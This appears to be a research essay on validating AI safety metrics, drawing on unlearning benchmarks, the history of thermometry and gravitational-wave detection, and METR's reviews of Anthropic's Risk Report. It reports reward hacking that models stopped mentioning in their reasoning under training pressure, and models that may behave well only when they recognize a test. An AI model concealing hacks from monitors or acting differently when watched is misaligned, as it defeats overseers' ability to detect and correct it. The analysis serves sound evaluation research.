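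Suppose training makes a language model's answers longer but lowers their true quality from 5.0 to 4.8. If the imperfect reward model and the gold reward model both add 0.5 for the extra length, the gold score rises from 5.0 to 5.3. Training with the imperfect reward model then appears to have improved the language model, when it actually made the answers worse. Wen and colleagues varied the reward models by flipping random labels, which adds different errors to each one but leaves their common bias in place.

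Replacing the gold model with one from another developer would help, although judges from different companies also share many errors. Prompts with answers that a program can check, such as the math and coding prompts that Frick and colleagues used, provide a more independent standard. For properties that programs can't check, people could rate a sample of the answers on which the gold model and the tested model agree, because any errors the two models share would be among those answers.

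Similarly, if a different model or a group of people wrote new reference explanations for Lai and colleagues' fidelity score, we could see how much of Gemini 3 Pro's lead was due to having written the originals.

### Training a model to improve its score

A metric that worked well when researchers validated it can stop working once developers train models to score well on it. Training rewards anything that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the property the metric is meant to measure. The score then no longer provides independent evidence about the trained model.

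Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google put direct training pressure on the model's written reasoning and examined the effect on reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

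If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Counting only the mentioned hacks would have shown a 10% improvement, and counting hacking terms would have shown a much larger one.

Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one pair of runs and the signs of hacking in the solutions are indirect. The reasoning also remained partly useful, since it still contained mentions of nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end.

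Optimizing a metric doesn't always have such bad effects. Zhou and Shah deliberately searched for the explanations that would score highest on two common metrics. *Comprehensiveness* deletes words from the most to the least important, one more each time, and averages the drop in the classifier's confidence. *Sufficiency* starts from an empty text, adds words in the same order, and averages how far the confidence remains below its original level. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so the search maximized

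target score = comprehensiveness − sufficiency

The classifier labelled movie reviews as positive or negative. For each review, the search ranked the words one at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at every step. The resulting explanations scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method.

Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search had exploited the metric it optimized. The search's explanations mostly still scored well on four other metrics. Random explanations scored highest on one of the four, and Zhou and Shah concluded that this metric was flawed. But all four also measure how deleting or adding words changes the output, so they may share the weaknesses of the optimized metric.

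The stronger check used planted words. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, then changed the text to match, for example by inserting "terrible" into reviews with a negative label and "excellent" into those with a positive one. A classifier that learned to predict the labels had to be using the planted words. The researchers knew which words these were, but the search had no access to that information. The table gives the target score and the average share of the relevant words that each method ranked at the top, over six versions of this test:

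| Explanation method | Target score | Relevant words found |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best score | 0.720 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.20 |

Zhou and Shah conclude that their results largely dispel the worry about optimizing a metric, and the search did no clear harm. But the search found no more of the relevant words than LIME did, so its higher target score doesn't mean its explanations were more accurate. The target score distinguishes good methods from bad ones but doesn't reliably rank the best ones.

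The search had few ways to exploit the metric because it could only reorder about 19 words per review and couldn't change the classifier. Keeping one partial ranking instead of 100 already gave a score of 0.697, so there was little more to gain. Google's training run changed the model that wrote both the solutions and the reasoning, and that model could leave a few words out of its reasoning and still use the hacks. Before using a metric as a target, developers should look for changes like this that would raise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

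Even choosing among finished models is a mild form of optimization. *OpenUnlearning* gave each unlearning method 27 tuning trials and chose the best by forgetting and utility. It left privacy out of the selection because privacy tests need a retain model, one never trained on the facts to be forgotten, and developers don't usually have one. GradDiff, one of the methods, reached a forgetting score of 0.97, far past the ideal of 0.31 set by the retain model. GradDiff's privacy score, which was not used in tuning, was 0.003, compared with 1.00 for the retain model.

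Lee and colleagues' results also show how a selection rule can produce the evidence that seems to support it. When they added the Depth Score to the formula for choosing the best version of each method, the chosen version of NPO had a Depth Score 0.199 higher than before. A formula that rewards the Depth Score will tend to choose models with higher Depth Scores, whatever the score measures, so such increases do not by themselves show the shift toward deeper erasure that Lee and colleagues describe. A more independent test would be to retrain the old and new choices on the forget set and compare how fast they recover the facts.

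### Calibrating a detector for an unknown signal

The sociologist Harry Collins described a more general version of the problem in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example is the early search for gravitational waves. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminum bar was detecting about seven bursts a day, far more than theory allowed. Six other experiments found none. As Feiten explains in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Collins saw that physicists could tell whether a detector worked only if they knew whether detectable waves were reaching Earth, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins calls this the *experimenters' regress*.

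The physicists tried to avoid this circularity by calibrating their detectors with artificial pulses. Weber's critics could detect the pulses, and their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. Collins objects that calibration works only if the artificial signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one. One researcher argued that an electrostatic pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar, and used a small rotating bar as the source instead. Collins thinks that Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting calibration with electrostatic pulses, and that calibration helped settle the dispute only because the physicists agreed on how to interpret it.

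Models with planted knowledge or behavior are also artificial signals. A metric's success on them is evidence about natural cases only if planted and natural cases affect the metric in similar ways. This is hard to check because nobody knows the truth about the natural cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) defends the philosopher Allan Franklin's different reading. Besides calibrating, Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and they ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data without finding his effect. They also discovered that a programming error had produced false matches between his two detectors. Weber had even reported matches between recordings that turned out to have been made four hours apart, which amounts to failing a null test. The encyclopedia concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject his results.

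Collins replies that he never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. He is partly asking why scientists come to believe a result. In 2016, physicists announced a detection of gravitational waves that nobody in the mainstream doubted. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2016) still argued that "this time it is real" doesn't explain why they believed it.

Collins's point about calibration holds for testing metrics, but Franklin's examples show how to limit the problem. Each check on Weber's results relied on a different assumption, so someone who rejected the test with artificial pulses still had to explain the programming error and the matches four hours apart. Similarly, a metric that passes tests of planted models, null cases and recovery after quantization has more support than one that passes three tests of planted models.

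### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

The early history of the thermometer offers a more hopeful example. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, give these readings for thermometers that use different liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The readings agree at 0 and 100 because the makers set them to those values at the freezing and boiling points of water. Between those points, nobody could look up the true temperature to see which liquid gave the right reading. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*. We want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. To do that, we need a law X = f(Y), such as one that gives the temperature for each height of the mercury. But to test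 the law, we would have to know X already.

Safety metrics have the same structure. For example, X might be the knowledge left in a model, and Y the probability the model gives to the right answer. To learn how X and Y are related, we need models for which we already know X.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer fluids by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, water freezes at 0 and boils at 80, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc concluded that mercury was best. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton and others disputed this, and checking it required a reliable thermometer. De Luc's result therefore depended on a theory he couldn't test independently.

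In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a much weaker assumption, that an object has only one temperature at a time. If so, two thermometers of the same type should agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another, made from a different glass, read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340°C.

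Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that a thermometer is right. Several types could each be consistent and still disagree with one another, or every type could fail. Agreement between different instruments can mislead too. Critics rejected Josiah Wedgwood's method of measuring furnace heat from the shrinkage of clay, but the NYU notes quote Chang as arguing that the critics' own methods were just as poorly established. The main strength of those methods was that they agreed with each other.

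Chang's answer is *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using what we learn to correct it. For example, Regnault's apparatus used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes, even though he was showing that mercury was less reliable. This did little harm because the tubes held only a small amount of air, and because mercury and air thermometers agreed well at the moderate temperatures there. An imperfect instrument could therefore help build a better one. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that there was still no final proof. Someone had to judge when the readings agreed well enough to continue.

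### How far successive refinement works for safety metrics

Regnault's test is easy to apply to AI safety metrics. Researchers can vary a choice that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a judge's instructions or the number of latents in a probe, and check whether the metric still ranks models in the same order. Many metrics fail this test, including sparse probing, which gave conflicting rankings of similar SAEs with one latent and with ten. The test is a good first step because it needs no ground truth and almost no theory. However, a metric that passes may still measure the wrong thing.

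Unlearning research also has a starting point for refinement. Models trained with and without a set of facts work somewhat like the boiling and freezing points of water, because researchers can agree on the two extremes before they agree on the cases in between. *OpenUnlearning* expects researchers to need new and more adversarial models as metrics improve, which is similar to what Chang describes.

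But refinement requires a single quantity to measure. Regnault could assume that an object has one temperature. A model, however, may state a fact in response to one prompt, withhold it in response to another, and recover it after brief retraining. Two unlearning metrics that disagree about that model may both be right, but about different things. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* raises a similar objection about medicine, arguing that people can standardize the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life, even though developing measures of the two has much in common.

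Some safety properties, like temperature, have a fixed meaning, so researchers can improve their estimates of them over time. One example is the chance that a model states a particular fact within 100 attempts using a given set of attacks. Honesty and harmlessness are more like quality of life, because what counts as an honest or harmless answer depends partly on the situation and on people's values. Researchers have to decide what to measure for these properties, even if their measurement methods improve.

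Safety metrics are harder to validate than thermometers because developers can train models to score well on them. This training can change the relationship between the score and the property it is meant to measure, so evidence from earlier models may no longer apply. Repeated testing could then make a metric look more reliable each year while it becomes less accurate. To prevent this, evaluators need to withhold some test models and checks from developers, and to retest each metric on models already optimized for it.

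## Choosing and combining metrics

A developer may have to base a single decision about a model on a dozen scores. Benchmarks often combine such scores into one number. The rule for combining them can determine which method ranks first, even if every metric is accurate.

### How the combining rule picks the winner

*OpenUnlearning* compared eight unlearning methods on three scores. Forgetting combines four memorization metrics, reversed so that a higher score means less knowledge. Privacy measures how closely the results of four membership inference tests match the retain model's. Utility combines performance on other questions with how fluently the model writes about the forgotten authors. The last two columns below are the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and the ordinary average of all three scores.

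| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Without privacy | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
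| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

When the harmonic mean includes all three scores, SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, ranks first. GradDiff, which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely and the other answers more likely, ranks last. If the privacy score is left out, GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO sixth.

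For three scores, the harmonic mean is

HM(a, b, c) = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

GradDiff's harmonic mean is 3/(1.03 + 333.33 + 1.27), or about 0.009. The privacy term is so large that perfect forgetting and utility scores would still give about 0.009. The ordinary average of the same scores is 0.59, which puts GradDiff second.

The harmonic mean keeps two good scores from masking a very low one, but it also magnifies small differences in the lowest score. If GradDiff's privacy score were 0.03 instead of 0.003, it would still be very poor, yet the combined score would rise ninefold, to 0.08. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO all have privacy scores of about 0.06, so their order depends heavily on small differences that may be noise.

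### Checking the rule on reference models

Researchers can test a combining rule the same way they test a metric, by applying it to models whose correct rank they know. The retain model is the ideal result of unlearning, so no method should beat it. It comes first under both rules that include privacy. Without privacy, six of the eight methods beat it.

The published table without privacy makes this problem look smaller than it is. It lists the retain model's overall score as 0.58, the same as in the table with privacy, but the model's scores of 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility combine to only 0.47. The 0.58 was probably copied from the other table. Even at 0.58, the retain model, which is the ideal, would score lower than four of the methods.

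The cause is that the forgetting score keeps rising after a model has forgotten as much as the retain model. The retain model gets only 0.31 because it can still predict much of the wording of answers it never saw. One remedy is to reward closeness to that value:

adjusted forgetting = 1 − min(|forgetting − 0.31| / 0.31, 1)

GradDiff's adjusted forgetting score is 0 and SimNPO's is 0.97. If we combine adjusted forgetting with utility, the top three methods are SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU, the same three that lead when privacy is included. So the privacy score seems to matter here mainly because it penalizes excessive forgetting. But the adjustment, like the privacy score, requires a retain model.

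Some developers may have good reason to leave privacy out of the evaluation. For example, a developer removing instructions for growing a pathogen may not care whether outsiders can detect the removal. The retain model is then no longer the ideal, and the developer should say so and choose another reference, such as a model that experts have failed to get the instructions from.

Chen and colleagues used an ordinary average of forgetting, utility and robustness to compare ten unlearning methods on models that handle images. GradDiff and MIP-Editor, which edits selected neurons, tied for first at 0.647. The retain model, which represents ideal unlearning, scored 0.638, below three of the methods. The model that had not gone through unlearning scored 0.622, above three others. The gap between no unlearning and ideal unlearning is therefore 0.016, while the ten methods span about 0.10, so most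 of the differences between the methods must come from something other than successful forgetting.

Averaging also obscured the failure of plain gradient ascent, which reduced utility to 0.066 but still scored 0.574, partly because a model that can barely answer anything is hard to attack and so looks robust. A harmonic mean would lower its score to 0.17 and move GradDiff from joint first to fifth. But two methods would still beat the retain model, and four would fall below the model that never went through unlearning. Changing how the scores are combined can't fix this, because they barely distinguish the two reference models, which had learned nearly the same amount in this study.

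### Adding a metric and choosing the versions

Adding a metric can also change a ranking. Lee and colleagues scored the same eight methods on memorization, privacy and utility combined, at first measuring privacy only by membership inference. NPO came second with 0.752 and SimNPO third with 0.733. They then measured privacy as the harmonic mean of the membership inference score and their Unlearning Depth Score. NPO's privacy score fell from 0.875 to 0.725 because its Depth Score was only 0.619, while SimNPO's fell from 0.816 to 0.776. The two methods swapped places in the overall ranking, with SimNPO at 0.722 and NPO at 0.710.

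The swap might disappear if the methods were retuned with the new formula. Lee and colleagues picked the best version of each method with the old formula, then ranked those versions with the new one. Under the new formula, a different version of NPO scores best, and it has a much higher Depth Score. By definition that version scores at least 0.710, and it could beat SimNPO's 0.722. Lee and colleagues describe the swap as one between particular versions, not as proof that SimNPO is the better method.

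How researchers choose which version of each method to compare can matter more than how they combine the scores. AltPO's combined score was 0.15 in *OpenUnlearning* but 0.784 in the study by Lee and colleagues, where it came first. Both studies used the same base model and dataset and took a harmonic mean of the same three categories. The main difference was in privacy, where AltPO scored 0.06 in *OpenUnlearning* and 0.952 in the later comparison by Lee and colleagues. *OpenUnlearning* ignored privacy when tuning each method, while Lee and colleagues included it. The studies also tried different settings, so the treatment of privacy may not explain the whole gap. A ranking of methods should therefore state which scores the researchers could see while tuning.

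### Working through one disagreement

When two metrics disagree about a model, averaging them gives a number between the two and no information about which is right. It is better to investigate, starting with the cheapest checks. Suppose a company fine-tuned a chatbot on customer records and then used unlearning to remove 400 facts about 20 customers. The unlearned model's Extraction Strength is 0.09, which suggests that the facts are gone. Its Truth Ratio is 0.68, which suggests that some remain. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for the company to train several reference models. All the numbers here are invented:

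| Model | Facts it knows | Extraction Strength | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Trained on half of the facts | Half | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Three retain models | None | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 |
| Retain model after the same unlearning | None | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Original, trained to require a password | All | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Unlearned model | Unknown | 0.09 | 0.68 |

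The company first checks whether **noise** could explain the disagreement. The three retain models differ only in their random seeds, and their Truth Ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02. With so few models, a new score must differ from their average by about 0.10 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The unlearned model's Truth Ratio is 0.16 above the average, so the disagreement is probably real.

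Next, the company checks whether both metrics target the same property. If it promised only that the chatbot would not recite the records, Extraction Strength is the relevant metric, and a high Truth Ratio doesn't contradict it. But if it promised that nobody could recover the facts, both metrics are indirect evidence about whether anyone can, and at least one is misleading.

The company then scores reference models with known answers. Both metrics rank the original model highest, the retain models lowest and the half-trained model about midway, so neither metric is simply broken. Compared with these references, the unlearned model scores like a retain model on Extraction Strength but like a model that saw half of the facts on Truth Ratio.

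A **null test** can show whether the unlearning procedure raises the Truth Ratio even when there is nothing to forget. The company applies the same procedure to a retain model, which never learned the facts being removed. The retain model's Truth Ratio rises from 0.52 to 0.55, so side effects explain about 0.03 of the 0.16 difference. If it had risen to 0.68, the company could have dismissed the alarm.

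To check whether Extraction Strength misses hidden knowledge, which the null test can't show, the company needs **the known-truth test closest to its own case**. The pools in *OpenUnlearning* contain no models trained to hide facts, so the company trains a copy of the original model to hide the facts unless it is given a password. This copy answers 95% of the questions correctly with the password. Without the password, its Extraction Strength is 0.10, almost the same as a retain model's, but its Truth Ratio is 0.74. Extraction Strength can therefore miss suppressed knowledge in this chatbot, so its low score for the unlearned model is weak evidence that the facts are gone, though the test doesn't prove that they remain.

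What remains is a decision under uncertainty, which depends on **the cost of each error**. Let p be the chance that someone could recover the facts, L the cost of releasing the model if they can, and D the cost of holding it back unnecessarily. The company should hold the model back if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means

p > D / (L + D)

If a leak would do 100 units of harm and an unnecessary delay 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. After the password test, it would be hard to argue that p is below 9%, so the company should repeat the unlearning. If a leak would do only 2 units of harm, the threshold would be 83%, and release might be reasonable on the same evidence.

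### Separate scores and single alarms

Averaging repeated measurements of one property reduces noise, but averaging makes less sense for different properties that users value differently. *OpenUnlearning* gives the unlearning methods SimNPO and RMU nearly equal combined scores, 0.53 and 0.52. RMU forgets more but loses almost 40% of the model's utility, while SimNPO loses none. Few developers would consider the two interchangeable, so the separate scores are more useful than the combined one.

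Developers who need a yes-or-no answer can set a minimum for each score instead of averaging. Requiring at least 0.5 for privacy and 0.8 for utility would leave only SimNPO. They should set the minimums before seeing the results, because otherwise they can choose minimums that favor the method they prefer.

One bad score should sometimes outweigh all the good ones, most clearly when it directly demonstrates a failure. If a prompt makes an unlearned model state a customer's obscure medical condition, and retain models (trained without that customer's data) can't guess it, then the unlearned model still has the fact, even if ten other prompts failed to elicit it. A raised Truth Ratio is weaker evidence because it could have other causes.

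Letting any metric veto a release also causes false alarms. Suppose three metrics each catch 60% of models that hide knowledge and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, with independent errors. Of 100 models, 10 hide knowledge:

| Rule for flagging a model | Hiding models caught, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one metric raises an alarm | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| At least two do | 6.5 | 0.7 |
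| All three do | 2.2 | 0.01 |

The one-alarm rule catches the most hiding models, but more than half of its alarms are false. With twelve such metrics, it would flag 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, of clean models. Metrics that share errors would cause fewer false alarms but also catch fewer hiding models. If their errors were identical, each of the three rules in the table would catch 6 hiding models and flag 4.5 clean ones.

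Instead of vetoing a model, a single alarm can trigger a test that takes more compute, such as retraining the model on the forget set. This keeps most of the benefit of the one-alarm rule without rejecting every clean model that it flags. Lee and colleagues suggest using the Depth Score to avoid running quantization and relearning tests on every candidate. This is reasonable for narrowing down 150 models, but the final choice should still go through those tests.

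### When a reassuring result counts

An alarm can lead to further tests, but a reassuring result often ends the investigation. How much it should reassure depends on how often the method would give the same result for a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a method clears 95% of safe models. If it also clears 80% of dangerous ones, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

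0.2 × 0.80 / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.95)

or about 17%, hardly lower than before the test. If the method clears only 10% of dangerous models, the chance falls to under 3%.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

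Anthropic supports its claim that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the direct tests could make it look better aligned than it is, and similar behavior in earlier models could have made Anthropic's experience with them misleadingly positive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply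 taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

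A test result showing limited capabilities is also reassuring only if the test could have revealed greater ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the *Risk Report* covers, 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit from the tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment also drew on trends across earlier models and information from Anthropic, so its strength depends on them as well as on the test.

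A single verdict of "low risk" can also hide a disagreement about a warning sign. METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But the review also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone deciding whether to prepare stronger safeguards would need both findings.

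To estimate how often their methods would miss a dangerous model, developers can test them on a mix of ordinary models and models with planted flaws, without telling the evaluators which are which. If the evaluators clear 8 of 10 flawed models, their approval is weak evidence that a new model is safe. Even if they clear none, the true miss rate could be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence) because the sample is so small. The miss rate could be even higher for natural flaws that are harder to find than planted ones.
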